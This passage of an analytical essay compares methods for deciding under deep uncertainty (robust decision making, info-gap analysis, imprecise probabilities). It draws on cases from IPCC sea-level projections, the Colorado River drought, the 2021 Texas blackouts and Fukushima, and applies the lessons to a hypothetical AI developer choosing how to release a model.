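| Share of futures above the 0.01 limit | 12.5% | 24% | Open release |
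| Average yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.0046 | 0.0064 | Open release |
| Average chance in the worst tenth of futures | 0.029 | 0.024 | Vetted access |
| Chance in the worst future | 0.1 | 0.03 | Vetted access |
| Largest regret | 0.07 | 0.029 | Vetted access |

Open release usually does better but has a longer tail of very bad futures, so the recommended policy depends on whether robustness means doing better in most futures or avoiding the worst ones. Calling a policy "robust" without saying which measure was used hides that choice.

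McInerney and colleagues used a rule that makes the trade-off explicit. It ranks each strategy by

β × (average result) + (1 − β) × (average result in the worst cases),

where β, between 0 and 1, represents the decision maker's confidence in the best available probabilities. With the second and third rows of the table, a developer would choose open release if her β was above about 0.72 and vetted access if it was lower. She still has to choose β, but colleagues who disagree with her can see exactly what they disagree about.

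The choice of rule can also matter a lot in full-scale policy analysis. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked limits on total carbon emissions under several decision rules. It found that preferences about uncertainty mattered as much as the discount factor, which is the weight given to future costs and benefits.

A policy that does well in many futures is seldom the best in any one of them. Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured this trade-off on a standard test problem in which a town releases pollution into a lake that can suddenly and permanently change state. They compared three versions of RDM. In the first, a computer searched for promising policies in a single reference future. In the second, it repeated the search in several difficult futures, and in the third, it searched directly for policies that were robust across a whole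 set of futures. The more the search took robustness into account, the more robust the resulting policies were in later tests, and the worse they did in the reference futures. Policies that adapted over time were more robust but did not reduce this trade-off.

### Comparing what the methods need and what they miss

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Unknowns it can represent | How it misleads |
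|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario discovery | A simulation, a range for each input and a definition of failure | A simple description of when a policy fails | Unexpected combinations of inputs already in the model | People read the share of failed futures as a probability |
| Info-gap analysis | A best estimate, a limit and a rule for how errors grow | The largest error a policy can survive | Errors of unknown size around an estimate | A high score can depend on a poor estimate or on how the analyst scaled the errors |
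| Imprecise probabilities | A set or range of probabilities and a rule for choosing | A range of expected results for each policy | Disagreement about probabilities, and doubt about the analysis itself | Arbitrary end points can look like evidence |

*Analyzing Different Decision Making Methods for Situations with Deep Uncertainty* (Zhang and MacKenzie, 2017) recommends ordinary expected utility when people have high confidence in their probabilities and info-gap analysis when they have little information. This advice is reasonable for inputs somebody has identified, but to cover a pathway nobody has identified, all three methods still need a catch-all term, such as the fine-tuning risk m or the chance e that the analysis is flawed. The invented developer had no evidence for the size of either.

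### Why not choose the best expected outcome?

The standard alternative is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the policy with the highest total. The philosopher John Broome recommends this even for climate policy, where the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. He advises making the best estimates possible and keeping to expected value, because the theory behind it is so well founded.

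The usual objection is that a policy that is best under one estimate may be terrible under another that fits the evidence equally well. McInerney and colleagues compare such a policy to a narrow peak beside a deep valley. A slightly lower but much broader peak represents a policy that does almost as well if the estimate is right and avoids a large loss if it is slightly wrong. In their climate model, strategies that gave more weight to the worst cases cut emissions more in the near term. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied robust decision making across several climate-economy models, without assigning them probabilities, and also found that robustness favours faster cuts.

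A robust policy isn't always the best choice. McInerney and colleagues cite an earlier study of the lake problem, in which Lempert and Collins found robust strategies preferable when a possible catastrophe was deeply uncertain and decision makers had enough options to find a robust strategy. A developer who can choose only between two ways of releasing a model may not have enough options.

RDM and a best-estimate analysis gave opposite answers about the cost of government support for terrorism insurance. In 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government covers part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the Act would cost taxpayers money. RAND used RDM, running a model with 17 uncertain inputs thousands of times, and reached the opposite conclusion (Lempert,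 Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*).

The two most important inputs were the likelihood of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The government's analysts had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. The Act saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

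This is good evidence for testing many assumptions, but weaker evidence against using expected value. An analyst who averaged over plausible levels of compensation might well have reached RAND's conclusion. The government erred by fixing an uncertain input at an implausible value, and no rule for choosing policies would have corrected that.

### Is robustness expected value in disguise?

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, the rule that many RDM researchers recommend, which means choosing the policy that performs well enough across the widest range of possibilities. They look for a justification in principle because RDM has little track record. It is fairly new, and nobody can yet observe how decisions about the distant future turned out.

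One worry is that the rule relies on the kind of probabilities it is supposed to avoid. If a developer's beliefs are like Levi's divided committee, the natural complaint about a fragile policy is that only a few members favor it. The worst-case expectation rule is open to a similar complaint, because it follows the most pessimistic member and ignores the rest. Both complaints depend on counting members, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

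Suppose three members put the chance that q exceeds 0.0003 at 10%, 20% and 60%. If the developer thinks that one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be right, her own probability must be the average, 30%. She then has a single probability and could use it to calculate expected value. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection to placing probabilities on probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply, based on the work of the philosopher James Joyce, that no member of the committee is correct if the evidence is too incomplete to support a precise probability. The weights would then measure only how widely a policy is supported, not chances of being right, so using them to compute a single average probability would make no sense.

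They doubt that this reply is open to RDM researchers, who often describe probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct probabilities exist. Most RDM studies also count futures instead of probability distributions, and exactly one future will happen. In 1972, three operations researchers proposed an early measure of robustness and noted that using it was equivalent to giving every possibility the same probability, every acceptable outcome a value of 1 and every unacceptable outcome a value of 0.

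The charge applies to the invented example. An expected-value calculation would give the same failure rates, 33% and 24%, if the developer believed that L and q were spread evenly on logarithmic scales and cared only about whether the limit was exceeded. She can avoid the charge by using scenario discovery only to describe when open release fails, but then she has no ranking and still has to judge how likely those conditions are.

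### Why settle for good enough?

Someone who wants a policy that works in many futures can choose the one that is best under the largest number of probability assignments, rather than accept one that is good enough. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s, and RDM researchers cite it as an inspiration.

The economist Herbert Simon defended settling for a good enough option as a way to save effort. A person looking for a flat might take the first acceptable one instead of viewing every flat in the city. This argument doesn't carry over easily to RDM, because the analyst compares policies that have already been identified.

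The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that people may accept a good price for a house even if they could get a higher one with no extra effort. This seems a poor model for public policy because it could permit an option that is worse than another in every respect. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that passing the test can be necessary but not sufficient. If several policies do well enough across equally many possibilities, the decision maker can still reject any that are plainly worse than the others.

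Their main argument for "good enough" comes from voting. Suppose 60% of voters want a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% want only a tax. If each person votes for one option, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of it, its supporters may split evenly, giving each version 30%, and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this because most supporters of one version would also approve the other.

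Starr's rule works like an ordinary vote, with probability assignments as the voters, and robust satisficing works like approval voting. The danger of vote splitting is greater in policy analysis than in elections, because analysts can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. The hypothetical developer could list vetted access with weekly checks and vetted access with daily checks as separate options. Open release might then be best under more probability assignments than either version, even though it had not improved.

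The argument works only if "good enough" means meeting a fixed standard. RDM studies often use regret instead, which depends on the other policies being compared. Suppose the developer accepts any policy whose yearly chance of catastrophe is within 0.005 of the best available. If L is 10 and q is 0.0007, the chance is 0.007 under open release and 0.003 under vetted access, so both are acceptable. If she adds the option of not releasing the model, which has zero chance of catastrophe, open release becomes unacceptable even though its risk hasn't changed.

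RDM's developers defend regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think consistency matters more, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that no policy could have prevented it. Regret would be zero in that case, but the outcome would still count as a failure under a fixed limit such as 0.01 a year, which doesn't depend on the alternatives.

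They don't claim to have settled the matter. Approval voting may be better than voting for one option, but other voting systems don't require anyone to define "acceptable", and one of those might be better still. A fixed limit is easier to justify when it has independent meaning, such as a level of risk set by law, than when an analyst picked it for convenience.

Another possible defence is that a policy that performs acceptably in every future people have considered is more likely to avoid disaster in the futures they haven't. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this idea but are unsure whether to endorse it. It is plausible when one feature limits the damage from both known and unknown failures, as the power to withdraw a model can. But suppose the invented developer improved its safeguards until q could not exceed 0.00001. Open release would then meet the limit in every future its analysts had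 sampled, even with 100 attempts a year. If people who downloaded the model could still cause a catastrophe by fine-tuning it, the better safeguards would not reduce that risk.

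## What did climate assessment get wrong about surprises?

Climate scientists have dealt for decades with dangers that their simulations leave out. The best-documented example is the sea-level projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 member governments that recruits scientists to assess published research in cycles of five to seven years.

### The ice that the models left out

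In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) projected that average sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The bottom of this range came from a low-emissions scenario and the top from the highest-emissions scenario. Each scenario's range covered the middle 90% of model results, and the IPCC wrote that it could not assess how likely that range was to contain the actual rise.

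The IPCC's sea-level projections included the expansion of warming seawater, the shrinking of mountain glaciers, and changes in snowfall and melting on the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. But an ice sheet can also lose ice by flowing faster into the sea, for example after the floating ice shelf that held it back breaks up. Glaciers around both ice sheets had recently sped up, and the IPCC acknowledged that nobody yet had models of some key processes.

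As a placeholder, the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report assumed that the extra ice-sheet flow observed from 1993 to 2003 would continue at the same rate, which added about 3 centimetres to projected sea-level rise by the 2090s. If the extra flow grew in proportion to warming, the top of the projected ranges would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* labeled its column of sea-level projections "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It warned that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that scientists understood these changes too poorly to give an upper bound.

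Many readers took 59 centimetres as a ceiling anyway. On the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007), Stefan Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation, described articles that treated the figure as good news because the 2001 report's range had gone up to 88 centimetres. But the 88 included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice that the 59 mostly left out. The older range also ran to 2100 and was a 95% range instead of a 90% one. When the two reports were compared on the same basis, the expected rise had hardly changed.

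The German delegation had proposed removing the placeholder from the table so that readers could tell what the range contained, but found no support. Rahmstorf could not work out how far the 59-centimetre upper limit would fall without it. He also noted that the sea-level range, unlike the temperature range printed beside it, ignored the tendency of warmer land and oceans to absorb less carbon dioxide. Including this effect would add roughly 15 centimetres to the top of the range. He concluded that nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre.

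Rapid ice loss was a known possibility, not an unknown unknown. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) quotes John Mercer's 1978 warning of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica. The first three IPCC reports left rapid ice flow out of their projection tables because their authors thought a large contribution from Antarctica within a century was unlikely. By 2007, surprising observations had led IPCC authors to withdraw that judgement. Although they were now less sure about the ice, the published ranges had narrowed, mainly because they knew more about the parts they could model.

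### How likely is "likely"?

The IPCC describes uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the strength of the evidence and how well it agrees. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert et al., 2024) explains why one scale can't replace the other. If rain tomorrow is likely, a dry day is unlikely, but low confidence in a forecast of rain doesn't mean high confidence in a forecast of dry weather.

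In 2013 the IPCC published "likely" ranges for sea level. It took the middle 90% of model results and gave that range only about a two-thirds chance of containing the truth, to allow for flaws in the models. RealClimate (2021) called the argument for this "rather ad-hoc". The adjustment also confused people who used the figures. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 ranges without an IPCC author's help, and none used the intended probability of about two-thirds. Four gave the range a 90% probability, and the fifth used the official "at least 66%".

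This mistake makes the risk look smaller to a planner. If the probability outside the range is split evenly above and below it, the chance of a rise above the top of the range is about 17% under the intended meaning but 5% under the 90% reading.

Another problem arises when one range carries both labels, as in the IPCC's 2021 report, which gave "likely" ranges with "medium confidence". Take a hypothetical range that leaves a 17% chance of a higher rise if the models include everything important. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that they omit a process that would push the sea above the range. The chance of exceeding the top is then

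0.8 × 17% + 20% ≈ 34%,

twice what the word "likely" suggests. "Medium confidence" tells the reader that some such doubt exists but not how much probability it adds outside the range.

Lempert and colleagues note that the IPCC normally gives probabilities only when it has at least high confidence, but made an exception for sea level. They also summarise broader criticism from the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, among others, who argue that the IPCC quantifies probabilities that the evidence doesn't support, makes too little use of imprecise probabilities and gives too little attention to extreme outcomes.

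### Two ranges in one table

In 2021 the IPCC gave figures for poorly understood ice processes alongside its main projections. For very high emissions, it projected the following rises in sea level from the 1995–2014 average.

| Projection | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range, medium confidence | 0.63 to 1.01 m | 0.98 to 1.88 m |
| Higher rise that cannot be ruled out, low confidence | Approaching 2 m | Approaching 5 m |

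These figures come from several probability distributions for sea level, each treating the ice sheets differently. Two used results from groups of ice-sheet models. A third used a single model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse, and a fourth used expert judgement.

The IPCC combined the distributions in probability boxes, or p-boxes, which are a way of drawing imprecise probabilities. If three methods give 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6 metres as the level the sea has an 83% chance of staying below, the p-box runs from 0.8 to 1.6 metres at the 83rd percentile. Its width shows how much the methods disagree. The IPCC made a medium-confidence box from the two groups of models and a wider, low-confidence box that also included the cliff model and the experts' estimates.

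A dashed line on the summary's main sea-level chart shows a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", in which strong warming leads to early break-up of ice shelves and widespread instability in Antarctica. The line marks the highest 83rd percentile in the low-confidence box, so the distribution that produced it still gives a 17% chance of a larger rise under very high emissions. Readers could mistake the line for a new upper limit. The label is also awkward, because the IPCC's definition of "low-likelihood" includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known".

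Kopp and colleagues, many of whom worked on the IPCC reports, argue for putting both kinds of uncertainty into the main tables and charts, because caveats tend to disappear as regional scientists adapt these for local use and officials then reduce them to a few numbers for building codes and land-use plans. In 2013 the IPCC warned, even in its tables, that a collapse of part of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre to sea level. Four of the five regional assessments considered extra ice loss, but only one cited that warning as a reason.

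They also recommend showing when the sea might reach a given level, because a planner may care more about when a harbour wall becomes too low than about how far the sea rises by 2100. They repeat the IPCC's advice that people with little tolerance for risk, such as those planning critical infrastructure, should consider rises above the likely range. They acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the new presentation leads to better plans.

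High-end projections can also change too quickly to plan around. *Perspective on Regional Sea-level Change and Coastal Impacts* reports that authoritative high-end projections changed by a metre or more over 11 years, while middle estimates stayed fairly constant. Large coastal projects take two or three decades to plan and build, so a city that followed each new high-end projection would have to keep redesigning its projects.

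### Models can agree and still be wrong

Agreement between sources raises the IPCC's confidence in a finding, and its guidance gives most weight to independent lines of evidence. Climate models are only partly independent because research groups share code, data and theories. If the errors of 20 models have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

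independent models. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise this figure above two. An error that every model shares also does nothing to widen the spread of their results, so a narrow range can be a sign of a common mistake.

In 2007, for example, global models projected that the Antarctic ice sheet would gain mass, because a warmer climate would bring more snow while most of the surface stayed too cold to melt. Measurements from 1993 to 2003 were uncertain but suggested a net loss, mostly or entirely because of recent changes in ice flow. The models may well have been right about the snow, but their agreement was poor evidence about the ice sheet as a whole because they all lacked a good account of rapid flow.

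The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving an average of 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003, when the measured rise was 1.8. The IPCC acknowledged in its full 2007 report that its projections might therefore be too low, but Rahmstorf and others tried unsuccessfully to have the discrepancy mentioned in the summary.

Scientists have since explained much more of the sea-level record. Kopp and colleagues cite estimates that expanding seawater caused about 38% of the rise from 1900 to 2018, glaciers 41% and the polar ice sheets 29%, with water stored on land offsetting 8%. Slangen and colleagues (2022) found that the IPCC's 2013 projections agreed closely with observations from 2007 onwards. This is good evidence that the models handle familiar processes well, but much weaker evidence about an ice-sheet collapse that has not yet happened. Models still disagree about whether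 Antarctica will raise or lower sea level this century.

The scenarios in a set can also all miss the same possibility. *Lost in Projection* (Curran, Hardaway and Logan, 2026) describes modelling which suggested that Melbourne had enough water until 2020 even under "severe climate change". Over the next three years, the supply never exceeded half its long-term average, and in 2006 it reached record lows. Natural variation can cause a few dry years, as can climate change, but the city runs short of water either way. The scenario was "severe" only compared with the others in the study.

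The IPCC's 2021 report has a gap of this kind. It gives low-confidence sea-level projections only for low and very high emissions, because researchers had not studied the levels in between, including those that current policies lead to.

### Would better wording have helped?

Ice flow was missing because no model of it existed, a failure of method that better wording could not have fixed. Comparing 88 centimetres with 59 was a failure of use, because the information needed to avoid it was in print. The placeholder was partly a failure of method, because the authors had no good way to estimate future ice flow, and partly one of use, because they could have kept their guess out of a range made mostly of better estimates.

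City planners still often misuse sea-level scenarios. Curran and colleagues reviewed 39 climate risk assessments, submitted by 37 cities and published between 2018 and 2022. Only 54% presented sea-level rise as deeply uncertain. In 71% of the decisions based on sea level, planners treated one scenario as a projection to plan for, though it was meant to help them explore what might happen. The plan for Alameda, California, stated that "24 inches of sea level rise will occur in 2050". Many cities would have begun their assessments before the IPCC's 2021 report came out, so the review does not cleanly test the effect of that report's new tables.

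Planners can reasonably choose one scenario when they design a sea wall, because the wall can have only one height. But they should also consider what would happen if the sea rose above it and whether anyone could raise the wall later.

### How far has the IPCC adopted methods for deep uncertainty?

An IPCC report first discussed robust decision making in 2001. The IPCC's 2005 guidance for its authors mentioned policies that avoid bad results across many futures, but didn't explain how to find them. The sixth assessment, which included the 2021 report, was the first to define deep uncertainty in its glossary. The assessment also used the low-confidence sea-level projections to test adaptation pathways, which are plans that begin with modest steps and set conditions for taking larger ones.

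The IPCC has adopted the ideas behind these methods more than the algorithms. For physical changes and their impacts, it mostly used five scenarios chosen in advance. For ways to cut emissions, it assessed more than 1,200 scenarios, then selected a few as illustrations by expert judgement instead of scenario discovery. Lempert and colleagues suggest that the next assessment start from the decisions people face, test possible actions in about a dozen typical settings and describe when each action would stop working. Most of them were IPCC authors and several helped develop these methods, so they are knowledgeable but not neutral judges of the methods' value.

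Worst-case rules are less popular among economists. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, Cai (2025) judges that choosing the policy with the best worst case is often too conservative. To illustrate with invented numbers, a strict policy scores 90 if climate damage is mild and 60 if it is severe, while a moderate policy scores 100 and 55. The worst-case rule picks the strict policy, giving up 10 points if damage is mild to gain 5 if it is severe. Someone maximising expected value would choose the strict policy only if the probability of severe damage were above two-thirds.

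Minimising the largest regret, which Cai considers less conservative, favours the moderate policy, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 10 for the strict one. But whether a rule is too conservative depends on how bad the worst case is. If the moderate policy scored zero in the severe future, both rules would pick the strict one.

*Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) takes a middle course by adapting the rule that McInerney and colleagues used, with β again standing for confidence in the probabilities. Suppose a site would flood 0.01 times a year on average under the standard projections and 0.5 times under the worst case. With a β of 0.9, the planner uses

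0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 floods a year,

nearly six times the standard figure. However, the method takes its worst case from the 99.9th percentile of the same projections that the planner doesn't fully trust. If those projections omit something important, the worst case may omit it too.

### What carries over to AI

The communication failures could easily recur with AI. If the invented developer published a 0.001 yearly chance of catastrophe under open release, with a note that the figure excluded changes people make to the model after downloading it, many readers would probably remember only the 0.001. A separate row for modified copies, marked "low confidence", would be harder to overlook. If nobody could defend a figure for that row, the table should still include it, marked "no upper limit known".

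AI assessors should also be careful about treating agreement between teams as confirmation. The teams may have reached similar estimates because they started from the same threat scenarios, used the same test prompts or relied on the same language model to judge the answers.

AI assessors lack the physical knowledge that limits what climate scientists have to guess. Nobody knows how fast the ice will flow, but Rahmstorf could estimate that melting all of Greenland's ice would raise the sea by about 7 metres, and melting all of West Antarctica's by about 6. Geological evidence shows that the sea was probably 5 to 10 metres higher around 125,000 years ago, when the world was about as warm as it is now or slightly cooler. Tide gauges and satellites can also show whether the sea is rising faster than expected while there is still time to revise a plan.

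AI risk has no known equivalent of the volume of an ice sheet, and no record of past catastrophes to compare with a model. Assessors could copy the IPCC's low-confidence range, but they would have to base it mostly on expert judgement about pathways the experts had already imagined.

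## Where did planning for water, power and floods fail?

Agencies that run dams, power grids and flood barriers must make decisions based on uncertain forecasts, and some have tried the methods described above. Someone had identified the danger in advance for the Colorado River, the Texas power grid, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and the Thames Estuary. These cases show how planners handle identified risks, which should be easier than handling unidentified ones.

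### A drought on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states, as well as part of Mexico. Legal agreements allocate 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres): 7.5 million to the four Upper Basin states, 7.5 million to the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada, and 1.5 million to Mexico. Use and evaporation typically exceed the river's flow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River*. Water stored in two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, has made up the difference. The reservoirs were almost full in 1999 but had lost about half their combined storage by 2005.

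In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the Colorado River's big dams, began a study with the seven states in the river's basin and brought in RAND to apply robust decision making (RDM). The *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) combined four scenarios for the river's flow with six for demand and two sets of operating rules, in more than 20,000 simulations running to 2060.

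Three of the flow scenarios were based on past flows. One replayed a century of measurements, another replayed nearly 1,250 years of flows reconstructed from tree rings, and the third blended the two records. Their average flows were 14.7 to 15.0 million acre-feet a year. Only the fourth scenario, which used 112 climate projections, allowed for further warming, and its average was 13.7 million.

Scenario discovery then showed that the Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The analysts called these conditions "Low Historical Supply" because the river had already been through them.

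The analysts also counted how often, without new measures, Lake Mead would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level, which was then the lowest level at which southern Nevada could pump from it. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Report G* (2012), this happened in 13% of futures for 2012 to 2026 and 40% for 2041 to 2060. These percentages are not probabilities, because the analysts gave the four flow scenarios equal weight, and three of the four included no further warming.

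The Colorado River drought got worse. An expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Colorado River Faces ‘Devastating Consequences’ If Another Dry Winter Lands, Experts Warn* put the river's flow since 2020 at about 10 million acre-feet a year. Six years at that rate would total roughly 30 million acre-feet less than six years at the long-term average. The largest shortfall in the tree-ring record was 35 million acre-feet, and some droughts in it lasted as long as 16 years. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) refers to the drought's "unexpected severity and length".

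Lake Mead fell below 1,050 feet in 2022, as it had in 31% of the simulated futures for 2012 to 2026. Lake Mead and Lake Powell both hit record lows in the summer of 2026. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that their combined contents were the lowest since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

### Was it the analysis or the politics?

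The 2012 study did include a plan for acting in time. Its analysts tested four packages of measures, such as water conservation, reuse and desalination, and had the simulation start each measure only when "signposts" showed it was needed. One signpost combined a Lake Mead level of 1,060 feet with an average flow of 13.51 million acre-feet over the previous five years. It gave three years' notice of a serious Lower Basin shortage. By 2060, the measures' annual cost was over 25% lower with signposts than if all of them had started as soon as possible.

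But the Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that the signposts didn't show when to begin feasibility studies, apply for permits or start construction. Three years is a short time to build a desalination plant. The packages also made little difference to Lake Mead before 2027, mostly because few measures would be ready. A later RAND analysis found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow was about 30%, the packages would probably not be enough and the region would need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

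The study therefore identified the danger but offered no remedy for the present crisis. As its introduction states, it also did not decide who should use less water. Its simulations did show what that decision would involve, since one set of operating rules kept Lake Mead higher by delivering much less water to the Lower Basin.

The current rules date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation again used methods for deep uncertainty to compare possible replacements, but the states couldn't agree on how to share the cuts. In June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record, the Bureau announced it would impose a ten-year plan if the states still couldn't agree (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*).

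The Interior Department issued its decision on 21 August. It cuts supplies to the Lower Basin but leaves reductions in the Upper Basin voluntary (Bolster 2026, *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*). Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply (ABC15 2026, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*). That comes to 1.52 million acre-feet over 2027 and 2028. The 2012 study had classed any Lower Basin shortage of more than 1 million acre-feet over two years as unacceptable, and Arizona's cuts alone exceed that.

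Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet of Colorado River water, and it sued the Interior Department within days (Heath, 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). Arizona joined the case in October (Heath, 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). The Central Arizona Project, which supplies the state's most populated areas, then asked to join while it was still trying to finalise an agreement with California and Nevada covering the period through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

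Most of the failure was political. The states had known since 2012, from a study they helped write, that the river might not meet their demands. Better flow scenarios would have strengthened the warning but would not have settled whether Arizona's farms or Colorado's cities should give up water. RDM can clarify that disagreement about values but cannot resolve it.

### Texas plans for one problem at a time

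In Texas the analysis itself was badly wrong. Before the winter of 2020–21, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, published scenarios for very high demand and very heavy power plant outages, but the storm of February 2021 exceeded both.

| | ERCOT's extreme winter figures | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW, by ERCOT's later estimate of demand without blackouts |
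| Generation out of service | About 14,000 MW | 34,000 MW on average over two days |

The outage figure for February comes from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Demand exceeded the extreme scenario by about 9,600 MW and outages by about 20,000 MW, so underestimating power plant outages mattered more than underestimating demand. ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of blackouts to stop the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

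ERCOT had largely tested for high demand and heavy outages separately, but severe cold causes both. People turn up their heating while equipment freezes at power plants and gas wells. Many power plants burn gas, and many of the sites that produce and move gas run on electricity. When utilities cut power to some of those sites during the blackouts, less gas reached the power plants.

Suppose extreme demand and extreme outages each have a 1% chance in a given winter. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 200 if extreme demand brings extreme outages half the time.

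Sorting failures by cause can hide this kind of connection even afterwards. T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* gives ERCOT's count of 51,173 MW unavailable at the worst moment, including plants that were already out of service before the storm. ERCOT attributed 54% of this to weather and only 12% to fuel shortages. But Utility Dive (2021) reports that 57% of the more than 1,000 generating units affected across the region burned gas, and that most of these gas units had trouble getting fuel. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ERCOT's are shares of capacity in Texas at a single hour and Utility Dive's is a share of units over the whole event. The two causes can also overlap, since frozen gas wells can lead to fuel shortages.

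The danger of cold weather to the Texas grid was known before the 2021 storm, so it was not an unknown unknown. The blog Energy Policy Update (2011) described blackouts in Texas during the cold of February 2011, when gas supplies also ran short. FERC and NERC investigated and recommended better preparation for cold weather, but Texas left most of the measures voluntary. The 2021 storm was the fourth time in about a decade that cold had put the American grid at risk, and an industry representative told Utility Dive that such events could no longer be thought of as black swans.

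### The wave at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. The figure was the height of a wave that an earthquake in Chile had sent to a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high reached the main buildings, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The earthquake had already cut off outside power. The water then disabled nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

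In 2008, TEPCO's staff calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible. They assumed a large earthquake off Fukushima, of a type that government seismologists had said could happen anywhere along that coast. Managers asked a committee of engineers to study the method further instead of building new defences. TEPCO gave the result to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

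A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and preventable. Courts have disagreed about how seriously TEPCO's managers should have taken the 2008 figure. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2025. A more cautious design was possible. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant, further up the coast, almost 15 metres above sea level, and it survived a wave of about 13 metres.

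Nuclear analysts would call the missing wave an example of completeness uncertainty, or doubt about what a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes this from parameter uncertainty, doubt about the value of an input such as a pump's failure rate, and from model uncertainty, doubt about how to represent a process such as the spread of a fire.

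Analysts sometimes knowingly leave out a hazard because they lack a good method or the time to include it. They can then estimate it separately or show that even a pessimistic figure would be small. They can't do this for hazards nobody has thought of, so for those regulators rely on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that should not all fail together.

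A large tsunami was a known hazard at Fukushima, but TEPCO had left it out of the plant's design. The layers of protection also failed together, because the generators and electrical equipment were low enough for one flood to reach them. Defence in depth can protect against a hazard nobody has identified, but only if the layers are independent.

### How often do reactors melt down?

Fukushima revived an old argument about whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) underestimates the chance of accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that a reactor operates. By early 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for a combined total of about 14,500 years, so at that rate we would expect about 0.7 meltdowns.

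| What to count | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors that melted down in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Accidents without Chernobyl | 2 | About 1 in 7,000 |

Critics of PRA point out that the rate in every row is worse than predicted. Some also count earlier partial meltdowns at small or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, which would raise the rate further.

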